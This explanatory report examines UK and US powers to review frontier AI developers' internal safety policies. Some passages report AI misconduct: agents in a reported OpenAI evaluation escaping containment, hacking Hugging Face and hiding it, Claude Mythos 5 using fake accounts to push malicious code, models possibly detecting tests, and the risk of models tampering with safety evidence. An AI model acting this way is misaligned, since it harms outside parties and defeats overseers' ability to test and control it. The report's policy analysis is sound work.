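# UK powers to review and change AI companies' internal policies

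## What internal AI policies are, and what a power to review them would involve

An internal AI policy is a rule that a company sets for itself on how it develops, tests, secures, uses or releases AI, whether or not it publishes the rule. Before releasing a model, for example, a company decides how long to test it, which computers it may reach during the tests, who may copy its weights (the file of numbers that makes up a trained model) and whether staff may use it for their own work. Most of the policies discussed here belong to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind.

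As of December 2026, no UK regulator has an explicit general power to read these policies, judge whether they are adequate and order changes, though some partial powers exist. The data protection regulator can demand technical documents from AI companies, the financial regulator takes an interest in how firms govern their own use of AI, and a cyber security bill may add further powers. How far these powers reach depends on what the policies contain and on what "reviewing" one would mean in practice.

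### The main kinds of policy

The best-known kind of internal policy is the safety framework, which sets out dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards required at each. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published its first in September 2023. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026 and centres on a table. One row covers models that could significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic commits to maintaining protections that include classifiers (separate models that screen users' requests and the model's answers), access controls and rewards for outsiders who find ways round the safeguards. Another row covers models that could replace the company's entire research staff at competitive cost, or that double the pace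 of AI progress.

Only some of the measures in the table are commitments. A separate column lists more ambitious measures that Anthropic recommends for the whole industry, but the company says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It also keeps a roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as public goals rather than hard commitments. Anyone reviewing a framework would first have to work out which sentences bind the company.

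Rules for internal deployment cover how a company uses a model internally, often before or without public release. Anthropic's main published rule on this concerns disclosure. Every three to six months it issues a Risk Report, its own assessment of the dangers its models pose. If it decides between reports that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has publicly analysed, it has 30 days from that decision to publish an analysis. A designated executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, must approve relevant deployment decisions, but does so based on the company's own risk assessment.

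Containment rules determine whether a model under test can reach the open internet, other companies' systems or the passwords of the people running the test. The usual example is an internal OpenAI evaluation in summer 2026. According to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) escaped their testing environment, got onto the internet, hacked into the machine learning company Hugging Face and took steps to hide what they had done. Published containment rules are less detailed than they should be. Anthropic's framework covers containment mainly in its recommendations for the industry, where it suggests that developers will probably need some mix of compartmentalisation, code review and monitoring to stop their own models from committing sabotage.

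More is public about security, though not in much detail. In the public log of its policy versions, Anthropic (2026) lists controls it planned in October 2024: hardware keys, approval by more than one person for access to model weights, fake weights planted as bait for intruders, and sweeps of its offices for listening devices. The company kept the descriptions general to avoid helping attackers, which is a fair reason, but it means outsiders can't tell from the list whether the controls work. Confidential access would let a public body examine this kind of policy in detail without revealing those details to attackers.

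Incident reporting policies set out who is told when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* page describes three ways to report problems to the company, which are a web form for security flaws, a bug bounty programme and an email address for users' safety concerns. No general rule in the UK requires companies to pass such reports on to the authorities. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

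Companies also have channels for staff to raise concerns. Anthropic employees can report suspected breaches of the scaling policy, anonymously or by name, and can choose a recipient other than the Responsible Scaling Officer. The company promises to investigate and to protect them from retaliation. When Anthropic published the scheme, AIWI, a group that works on whistleblowing at AI companies, pointed out that it covers only breaches of the scaling policy. Other misconduct fell under policies that were not public at the time. OpenAI has published a more general policy. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, criticised it for routing concerns through the legal team, whose job would include defending the company against them. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry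 into AI security risks* (2026), former OpenAI and Anthropic employees also took their concerns to Parliament, giving evidence on 13 October 2026 about why they had left over safety.

Of these policies, safety frameworks are the ones developers usually publish. They tend to publish security rules in outline and staff policies late or in part, and they mostly keep the working rules for test environments and internal use private. Even a fairly open company gives its staff fuller or earlier access than the public. At least 200 Anthropic employees see its Risk Reports in full, while the public gets a redacted version with each redaction flagged. Anthropic's revised staff reporting policy took effect in February 2026 and was published in late March.

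The company also holds the power to change a policy. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the framework, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body with a formal role in the company's governance. Anthropic commits to publishing the new text on or before the day it takes effect, so the public may get no advance notice. The same two executives decide whether a Risk Report is adequate. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes one exception: the board and the Trust must both approve a decision to go ahead that rests partly on marginal risk, the argument that other developers' models create much of the danger anyway. These procedures apply to the top-level document, and a rule about which test machines can connect to the internet is unlikely to go to a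 board.

### Why look at policies as well as products

Most safety law concerns whether a product or service offered to the public is safe. Rough's briefing points out that AI risks can arise at any stage from development to use, and some of the worst arise early. Hugging Face was attacked by a model it was not a customer for. A thief can also copy a model's weights during development, before launch.

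Anthropic says in its framework that a model a company uses heavily for its own research may have the opportunity to influence how its successors are trained and to tamper with the evidence about their safety. If that happened, a check at the point of release would come too late, because it would rely on unsound evidence. The MPs' committee lists weak controls on training, containment and internal use as one gap, and missing safety evidence before release as another.

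Some researchers make the reasonable counterargument that safety depends on the setting in which people use a system as well as on what the model can do. The same chatbot poses different dangers when it summarises an article and when it gives medical advice. On this view, a regulator would learn more by examining how a hospital uses a system than by examining the laboratory that developed it. This seems right for risks to patients or borrowers, but the argument is much weaker for the risk of a model breaking out of a test, because that would happen in the laboratory.

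A better objection is that policies may not reflect what a company does. A company can ignore an excellent rule, or have careful engineers despite a poor one. A review of the text alone would therefore be nearly worthless, and a serious review would also have to examine records of what staff did. Anthropic already pays an outside firm to do something similar. About once a year, the firm checks whether the company followed the main procedures in its framework, but not whether the results were good.

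### Four powers, and a three-day rule

Suppose a frontier developer has an unpublished rule that a new model may be used inside the company after three days of testing. From the fourth day, engineers let the model write code and run experiments on the company's own systems. A public body's options for responding depend on which of four powers it has.

With a power to obtain the policy, the body could send an information notice, a legally binding demand for documents or answers. It would learn that the rule exists and, if it drafted the notice well, would also get the test logs, the list of models the rule had been applied to and a record of any occasions when managers cut the three days to two. Powers like this exist in the UK for particular purposes. *UK data watchdog to use new powers to prevent AI data protection* (Hersey, 2026) reported that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO),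 the data protection regulator, can now demand technical reports on AI models and summon witnesses. Without such a power, a public body hears of the three-day rule only if the company volunteers it or an employee leaks it. Obtaining the policy would not, by itself, change what the company does once the three days are over.

Whoever assesses the policy needs a standard for judging whether three days of testing is too short. A fixed minimum number of days would be easy to apply but probably foolish, since three days of automated tests on thousands of machines could cover more ground than a month of testing by hand. The standard could instead list the dangers that testing must rule out, or impose a looser duty of reasonable care. Either way, someone has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the first gap on the MPs' list is the lack of definitions of acceptable harm. The reviewer also needs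 expertise. In some fields, a regulator that lacks it can order a skilled person report, an independent expert's review that the company usually pays for.

Anthropic's framework contains a private approximation of these two powers. In certain cases, outside reviewers see a Risk Report with almost no redactions and publish their disagreements and their advice on reducing the risks. Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the Trust's approval, and the framework does not require it to follow their advice.

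A power to require a change would apply here. It usually takes the form of an enforcement notice, a binding order to take or stop specified steps. The body could order a longer testing period, or forbid internal use until the developer had checked whether the model could break out of its environment. This power goes further than enforcing a company's own commitments. The developer in the example is following its policy exactly, so a body that could act only on broken commitments could not intervene. Such a body might even encourage companies to commit to less.

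The last power is to enforce the order, by a fine, a court ruling or a restriction on doing business in the country. The committee observes that firms with headquarters in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach." Google DeepMind is based in London, but if a Californian company does its testing in California, a notice served on its London office may not reach the documents or the people who wrote them. The company's UK sales and staff give the authorities some leverage, though how much is uncertain. Enforcement also depends on state capacity. In the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the UK's AI minister, Narayan (2026), recalled that early laws protecting children in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them. The state set up an inspectorate in 1833, at first with four inspectors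 for thousands of mills.

### How the UK divides the work

The UK has no general AI Act. Its approach dates from March 2023, when the Conservative government published a white paper, or statement of government policy, called *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023). The white paper set out five principles. AI should be safe and secure, and it should treat people fairly. Organisations should be suitably open about their systems and able to explain them, and someone should be accountable for what the systems do. Anyone harmed should have a way to challenge the outcome and get it put right.

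The government chose not to put these principles into law, arguing that rigid requirements could hold back innovation. Existing regulators would apply them within their own fields, and there would be no new AI regulator. Ministers expected to add a legal duty on regulators to have regard to the principles later, unless the system worked without one. They also chose to regulate the use of AI rather than the technology itself. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025), a history of the UK's approach, describes it as less cautious than the EU's but more willing to address risks than that of the United States.

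Labour took office in 2024 promising binding rules for the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill to create them and has kept the sector-based approach. Bird & Bird's *AI regulation in the UK*, a law firm's survey of ten regulators, quotes a minister, Baroness Lloyd, who told Parliament in November 2025 that "AI is already regulated in the UK", with rules that depend on the context. According to the survey, the medicines regulator deals with AI that has a medical purpose. The Financial Conduct Authority applies its existing rules to financial firms that use AI, and at the time of the survey had taken no enforcement action over that use. The competition authority opened five merger investigations into AI partnerships and concluded in four that it lacked jurisdiction to go further.

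Two of the five principles, safety and accountability, plainly bear on the three-day rule. But a principle without a statute behind it gives nobody the right to demand a document, so each regulator has to find a power in its own legislation, and that power applies only within its field. A general-purpose model on its fourth day of use inside a laboratory is not a medical device, a bank's lending tool or a merger, so it falls outside the fields of the regulators that cover those things. The ICO has the most obvious grounds to get involved, because developers may have trained the model on personal information. It has said it will seek assurances from them on that point, but it would be concerned with the data and not with whether three days is enough.

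*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, found the law "patchy and confused", with many regulators and no single body to co-ordinate them. Ministers do have one broader power. According to Rough, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. As of October 2026, it had not used this power.

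People often confuse the three sorts of public body that appear throughout the debate. A regulator, such as the ICO, has powers from Parliament over a defined field and can use them even if a company objects. A government department works under a minister. It makes policy, brings bills to Parliament and writes secondary legislation (the detailed rules that an Act allows ministers to make), but it cannot order a company to change a policy unless a statute allows it to. The department that wrote the white paper used to be responsible for AI strategy. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced in July that the department's functions would be split up, with AI strategy going to the Cabinet Office.

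Without a statute, ministers can only ask companies to act. In the Cabinet Office's press release of 12 October 2026, *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks*, Narayan told companies: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." A developer could comply and still keep its three-day rule, because that rule applies before any release.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a team of more than a hundred technical experts within government, not a regulator or a department. The same July reorganisation moved it to the Cabinet Office. Its main job is to test advanced models before and after release. As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make companies hand over models and relies on their goodwill. AISI could probably judge the three-day rule better than any UK regulator,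 if the developer chose to share the rule with it.

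## The AI Security Institute: review by agreement

The UK government set up AISI in November 2023, the month it hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. It was called the AI Safety Institute until 2025. AISI tests models for dangerous abilities and for ways around their safeguards, does research on both, and advises ministers. The law does not require developers to give AISI access to their models.

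### From agreement to findings

Before a test, AISI and the developer agree terms in private. Matt Clifford, the Prime Minister's representative for the Bletchley summit, described some of these terms to MPs a week after the summit, in evidence for the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). One was "logging-free access", meaning that the company does not use what AISI's testers type to build later versions of the model. Besides protecting privacy, this helps protect sensitive knowledge, because the questions testers ask to check whether a chatbot could help with a biological attack may reveal what government scientists know about such attacks.

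Clifford thought testers should at least get the model in whatever form the public will get it. If the company plans to offer a chatbot, they test a chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune the model (train it further on their own data), testers have to try that too. If the company intends to give the whole model away, testers need the whole model. Clifford thought many companies would want to give more access than this.

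AISI tries to test models before release, while the developer can still change them or hold them back. It tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024 and shared the results with its American counterpart, as Alder reported for the news site FedScoop. No UK law specifies how long before release a developer must hand over a model. Clifford recalled that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious competitor, and he expected commercial pressure to make such long testing rare.

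AISI runs its tests with Inspect, software it built and made free for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that several other national institutes, including the American one, have adopted Inspect, and that AISI's tests before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities.

AISI tells the developer about weaknesses so that it can fix them, and tells ministers about broader risks. On 29 November 2026 it wrote to the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, that on the current course AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, though it called this highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). AISI also talks to Ofcom, the online safety regulator, which can act on problems within its remit.

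The developer decides what to do with AISI's findings, and Anthropic and AISI have disagreed about what one set of results meant. During an AISI evaluation, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that both organisations found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested, but explained the better behaviour of newer models differently. One explanation was improved training, and the other was that the newer models could tell they were being tested, in which case their good results would be weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. AISI can only argue for its interpretation of such evidence, whereas a regulator could act on its own. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that voluntary co-operation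 does not guarantee action when public and company assessments differ.

### Testing a model is not reviewing a policy

Test results determine which safeguards apply under a safety framework. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the company's own tests. Anthropic judged that the model could help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It held that view "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous Fable model.

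An outside tester could check this judgement by repeating the experiments. A policy reviewer would ask whether the line between the two levels is in the right place, which level a model should be given when the evidence is uncertain, and who in the company decides. AISI's published work is mostly about the experiments.

The two jobs can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose AISI tested the model in the three-day example and found that it could not break out of its environment. The rule allowing internal use after three days could still be bad, because it would also apply to the next model, which might be able to break out.

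AISI has examined safeguards, which fall somewhere between the model and the policy. Its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes continuing voluntary work with Anthropic and OpenAI, in which AISI specialists look for weaknesses in the companies' protections and help to strengthen them. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, a law firm's summary of the work as it stood in 2025, notes that the developers gave the government testers "deep system access". That goes beyond Clifford's minimum, but the job probably requires it, because a tester who sees only the finished chatbot learns that a request failed, but not which layer of protection stopped it or how close it came to getting through.

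In February 2026 Dame Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, reminded the AI minister that in an AISI report two months earlier, testers had got past the safeguards of every system they tried (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026). Safeguards that only a skilled team can beat still stop most people. But a framework that permits the release of a dangerous model on the grounds that its safeguards will hold relies on a prediction that AISI has repeatedly tested and found too optimistic.

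This is the closest AISI has come to reviewing internal policies in public. It does not appear to have published a verdict on any developer's framework as a whole, for example on whether the thresholds are low enough or the people who approve a release are independent enough. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, did criticise the leading companies' security, but in a newspaper interview after he had left. He told the Guardian that it was too weak to keep a hostile state from taking their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*).

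### What companies promised at Bletchley and Seoul

AISI's work is based on two sets of voluntary commitments. At Bletchley in November 2023, nine prominent developers of large language models made an agreement with the G7 countries and a few others, including Singapore, South Korea and Australia. The companies would work with governments, including their national security agencies, to test the next generation of models for the most extreme risks before release. The governments would build up their own capacity for testing and work towards shared standards, according to Out-Law News, a law firm's news service. China attended the summit but did not join the agreement. Clifford said this was because Chinese and western AI companies did not serve each other's markets, an argument that is weaker now that developers everywhere can download Chinese models.

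Unlike the Bletchley agreement, which was about models, the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments* were about companies' policies. Sixteen companies signed them at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to explain how the company would keep below them. If the company could not keep a model's risks below the thresholds, it would not develop or release the model. Signatories also promised to explain what part, if any, governments and other outsiders played in assessing the risks.

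Under the Seoul text, companies may withhold details from the public when publication would increase risk or give away too many commercial secrets. They should then share the details with trusted bodies, including their home governments, as appropriate. The home government of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta is the US government, so these companies could keep this promise in full without showing their unpublished rules to a UK body.

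Twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework by March 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had frameworks by the Seoul summit or shortly afterwards, and Meta published its framework days before the Paris deadline. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft by the deadline. It promised a final version within three months and took about six. Several signatories, including the French developer Mistral, had published nothing by the deadline. The commitments did prompt companies without a framework to write one, which is more than most voluntary codes achieve. But they set no penalty for failing to do so and left companies free to rewrite their thresholds afterwards, as several have.

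### When access failed

The first public sign of trouble with the Bletchley agreement came within about six months. Shortly before the general election of July 2024, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported that AISI had been unable to access some developers' models to test them before release. According to Rowe's *MPs on AI*, the committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused and publish the developer's reasons. Parliament knew that somebody had broken a promise about national security testing, but presumably could not find out who or why.

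Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without the safety report that usually accompanies a new model. It published a short document about three weeks later, which critics found thin. That August, sixty MPs and peers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaching the Seoul commitments. The company replied that it was keeping them, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous safety checks, including by AISI. This may be true, but it only partly answers the letter, because the signatories wanted to know at the time of release who had tested the model and what the testers had found.

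The most serious failure so far began on 1 September 2026, when Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described this as the first time AISI had not tested an Anthropic model before release. Anthropic said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to widen access. Claude Fable 5.1 went on general release at the same time, and AISI could presumably try it like any other customer. But Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cyber security, so testing it would better show how dangerous the underlying model is.

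*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) noted that AISI did test OpenAI's new Astra model that same week. The problem had appeared limited to one company until 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had examined them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the request covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched on 22 September.

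The American explanation was that Washington wanted to be sure its own systems were secure before its partners received the models. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), citing Politico's report, quotes a senior official who added that it was "because they're American companies" and said the same policy applied to every new frontier model. That claim is hard to reconcile with AISI's work on Astra three weeks earlier. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested, or the government had applied it unevenly.

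The White House reversed its position on 11 October. Butcher, citing the Telegraph, says this followed behind-the-scenes lobbying by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. The next day the Cabinet Office announced that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time from Politico's report to the reversal. If AISI got Mythos 5.1 only after the reversal, it waited nearly six weeks for that model.

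Nobody broke UK law in September, and it is not clear that anyone broke US law. The White House made a request, Anthropic appears to have complied, and AISI lost access to some of the world's most capable models. The reversal was equally informal. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), developers may now share models early without coming into conflict with the Trump administration. This administration or the next could make the same request again.

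### The case for working by consent

Narayan made the government's case to the Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026, seven months before the White House intervened. He said that most UK regulators judge a product after its release, whereas AISI can study a model and help reduce its risks beforehand. He called AISI's access to unreleased models "unparalleled globally" and saw no reason to change the institute's legal status, though he would keep the question under review.

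That case rests on an exchange that suits both sides. Clifford told MPs in 2023 that private companies cannot test properly for the gravest cyber and biological threats because they lack the state's knowledge of them. AISI can offer developers expertise they would struggle to hire, and in return it sees their models early. Developers also have a reason to be frank, since an engineer who shows AISI an unfinished safeguard may get back a list of weaknesses to fix. If the engineer expected that list to appear in an enforcement notice, the company's lawyers would want to attend the discussions. Some officials and researchers therefore fear that AISI would lose its access if it were made a regulator.

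AISI has also hired well, despite paying less than the private sector, and other governments have copied it. The strongest argument for not changing it is that few of its staff joined to draft notices and defend them on appeal, so a bad law could do it serious damage.

The argument is strongest for the part of AISI's job that depends on frankness, such as the joint work on safeguards, and much weaker for basic access. AISI never depended on the developer's goodwill alone, as the events of September showed, and trust between its scientists and Anthropic's could not have settled a dispute with the White House. A statutory right to test might not have settled it either, because Anthropic would have faced a UK demand and an American request at the same time. But Anthropic could at least have cited a legal obligation in its answer to the US government.

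Developers can also use evaluators other than the Institute. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI, tested Mythos 5.1 for its ability to speed up AI research, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with its own. Testing by a good outside evaluator is valuable whoever does it, but a developer that can choose its testers relies less on any one of them, and METR is not accountable to UK ministers.

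### AISI and the four powers

AISI has no right to see the three-day rule, the test logs or the list of models that staff used early. It may hear of the rule informally, since its testers work closely with company engineers. Burnham suggested to MPs on 30 November that independent experts might work inside the laboratories. That would improve on AISI's current access, because the experts could see directly what happened after the three days ended.

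AISI has a strong practical ability to assess companies' policies but no formal standing to do so. It has the people and software to judge whether three days of testing would catch a model that could break out, but it lacks an agreed standard to judge against. That could change. Narayan said in October that AISI would take a significant role in shaping international technical standards, and the government planned to publish a first list of areas for progress that same afternoon. How much danger to accept is a separate decision, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee says must rest with a government accountable to Parliament.

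AISI has no power to require a change, but it can try to persuade a company to make one. On safeguards it often has a good chance of succeeding, because a company rarely wants to leave a weakness unfixed once someone has pointed it out. Persuading a company to test for longer is harder, because the delay helps its competitors and the benefit goes largely to other people. With the three-day rule, AISI would be asking a company to slow down because of a risk that the company had already decided to accept.

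AISI has nothing to enforce if a company refuses it access. This is as true of Google DeepMind, which is also headquartered in London, as of companies in California. Its only remaining sanction is publicity, but the committee's 2024 report did not even name the developers that had refused AISI access.

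## When companies rewrite their own safety policies

OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025 and Anthropic rewrote its own in February 2026, which the Seoul commitments allowed. Each company relaxed a requirement partly because of its competitors. Anthropic made some of its practices stricter in November 2026. No UK body could have required, blocked or reversed any of these changes.

### OpenAI's clause on competitors

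The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyber security, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy (the ability to act without human direction). OpenAI would release a model only if it rated medium or lower with safeguards in place, and would stop developing any model it could not keep below critical.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyber security and AI that improves itself. It keeps only the top two levels from the first version, high and critical. A model at the high level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the critical level also needs them during development. Under both versions, OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are good enough.

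OpenAI removed persuasion from its main list of risks and said it would deal with it through other rules, such as limits on using its products for political campaigning. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that tests of whether a model could spread disinformation had gone from mandatory to voluntary.

Critics also objected to a new clause that allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In its post announcing the revision, OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would say publicly that it was making an adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

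A reasonable argument for the clause is that withholding an OpenAI model may prevent very little harm if anyone can already use a rival's similar model to plan a cyber attack. But the last condition is easy to meet when the rival has almost no safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the others. If several developers adopted such a clause, one company's careless release could lead them all to loosen their rules.

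In the same revision, OpenAI promised to write reports on its safeguards, a useful addition to its existing reports on whether a model had reached a dangerous level. UK officials could read whatever the company chose to publish of these reports, but could not demand the rest.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first framework, from 2023, Anthropic promised to temporarily pause training more powerful models if it could not keep up with the necessary safety procedures, according to wording quoted by PC Gamer. GovAI explains that this framework tied each level of capability to the protections needed to keep the risk acceptable, and the company was supposed to wait if those protections were not ready.

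Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. It introduced the current split between Anthropic's own commitments and its recommendations to the industry, and an appendix sets out commitments that relate to competitors. It also introduced Risk Reports and outside reviews of them, which gave the public more information about Anthropic's risks.

Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation as its reasons for the change, in a statement to Business Insider that Firstpost reported. Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic after it made the original commitments, argued for the change. The blogger Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Karnofsky thought making specific commitments had been a mistake and preferred to set goals to aim for. Critics replied that the old text had read as an unconditional promise,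 and that if Anthropic had meant to pause only when other companies did, it could have written that.

Karnofsky may be right that a pause by one company achieves little if its rivals carry on. But a promise to pause is most valuable when competition is intense, because that is when a company is most tempted to continue. Anthropic cited competitive pressure as a reason for dropping the promise.

The framework now also changes more often. Anthropic issued four versions between September 2023 and May 2025. It then issued version 3.0 in February 2026 and version 3.1 on 2 April, and had reached version 3.4 by 8 July. Frequent revision isn't bad in itself, since the models change quickly too, but a regulator without advance notice could spend months assessing a text that no longer applied.

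### Stricter rules that nobody required

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the delay would last at least six weeks and that Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to areas such as alignment (making models behave as intended). The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and said no incident had prompted the decision.

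*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which announced the delay, also describes an experiment in which Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. This is similar to the three-day rule, but the wait is longer and the scope is narrower. A reviewer would want to know what the company tests during the 14 days, what result would extend the wait, and whether engineers can use the model for other work in the meantime. Anthropic can choose how fully to answer those questions.

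It is uncertain how much the six-week delay helps. Amodei called it "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) posted to the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued at Anthropic during the delay. But the forecast is about when dangerous capabilities arrive, so even if it is right, a few weeks spent securing the weights could still be worthwhile.

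Anthropic had already announced temporary changes to slow its pace by early September, before the November delay. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the changes were a good first step. But he wanted slowdowns to be predictable and open to checking, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down." The November delay had the same weakness. A UK official could not have checked that the training run had stopped, or objected if Anthropic had restarted it the next day.

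*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. Karpf questions whether the industry should police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company had an obvious interest in the rules it was proposing. Amodei himself asks for legislation, including required risk assessments and independent evaluators with access like that of employees, and calls Anthropic's voluntary steps a start towards it.

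### Does UK law hold a company to its published policy?

UK law has no general rule requiring AI developers to follow their own safety frameworks. Other jurisdictions have begun to attach legal duties to such documents, and OpenAI keeps a separate governance framework written for Californian and EU law. The closest UK substitute is consumer law.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law as well as competition law. Until April 2025, it had to ask a court to rule that a business had broken consumer law. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 now lets it decide this itself, order the business to stop, and fine it up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The Act covers foreign businesses that direct their activities at UK consumers, so a Californian company selling chatbot subscriptions in Britain could face a case.

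To win a case, the CMA would have to show more than a broken safety policy. It would have to show that the company had misled people while promoting or supplying a product to consumers, and that this was likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, such as buying or keeping a subscription. Few subscribers have read a safety framework, so a claim in an advertisement would be much easier to connect to their decisions than a sentence deep in a technical document.

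The CMA would have a plausible case if the developer with the three-day rule falsely advertised that it tests every model for thirty days before anyone uses it, and customers cared about that claim. If the developer has never said anything about testing times, the CMA has no false statement to pursue. It could argue that the company left out information customers needed, but it would struggle to show that people choosing a chatbot need to know when engineers first used the next model.

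The Act also prohibits conduct that falls short of professional diligence, broadly the skill and care a business should show towards consumers. A breach does not require a false claim, so the rule might apply to a company that released a plainly untested chatbot. The rule is poorly suited to models used internally, because a model that escapes may harm another company or people who were never the developer's customers.

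Revisions made openly are even harder to challenge. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause in 2026 does not make that promise false when it was made in 2023, and the new text may describe the new policy accurately. The CMA would need evidence that the company had misled customers, for instance by continuing to advertise the old promise. The wording of a commitment also matters. The consumer regulations that the 2024 Act replaced had a provision on breaking codes of conduct, which covered firm, verifiable commitments but not aspirations. If the CMA made a similar distinction, Anthropic's roadmap of public goals would be a weak basis for a case.

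The CMA can demand documents when it investigates a suspected breach of consumer law, so it could obtain some internal policies. But winning a case would not give it power over how long a company tests its models. The developer in the example could withdraw the advertisement and keep the three-day rule.

The CMA opened its first eight investigations under the new powers in November 2025. They concerned online prices and selling tactics, such as charges that appear late in a purchase. The CMA does not appear to have used the powers against an AI developer for departing from a published safety policy.

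### What the American regulator asked for

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) also enforces consumer protection law, and in 2026 it used that role to investigate AI safety at OpenAI and Anthropic. Walker (2026) reported the investigation on 30 September in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*. Two weeks later, the FTC sent both companies civil investigative demands, which are legally binding requests for evidence ahead of a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) broke the news of the demands in *Scoop*, and CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* linked them to growing public concern about the most advanced models.

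Each demand ran to more than 50 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), which summarises Curi's report. The FTC wanted documents on security incidents and the companies' safeguards, along with marketing material and details of their privacy policies. It also planned to question senior executives and send demands to other AI organisations. These details came from one person familiar with the investigation. If they are right, the FTC could well obtain unpublished rules on containment, and perhaps the related test logs.

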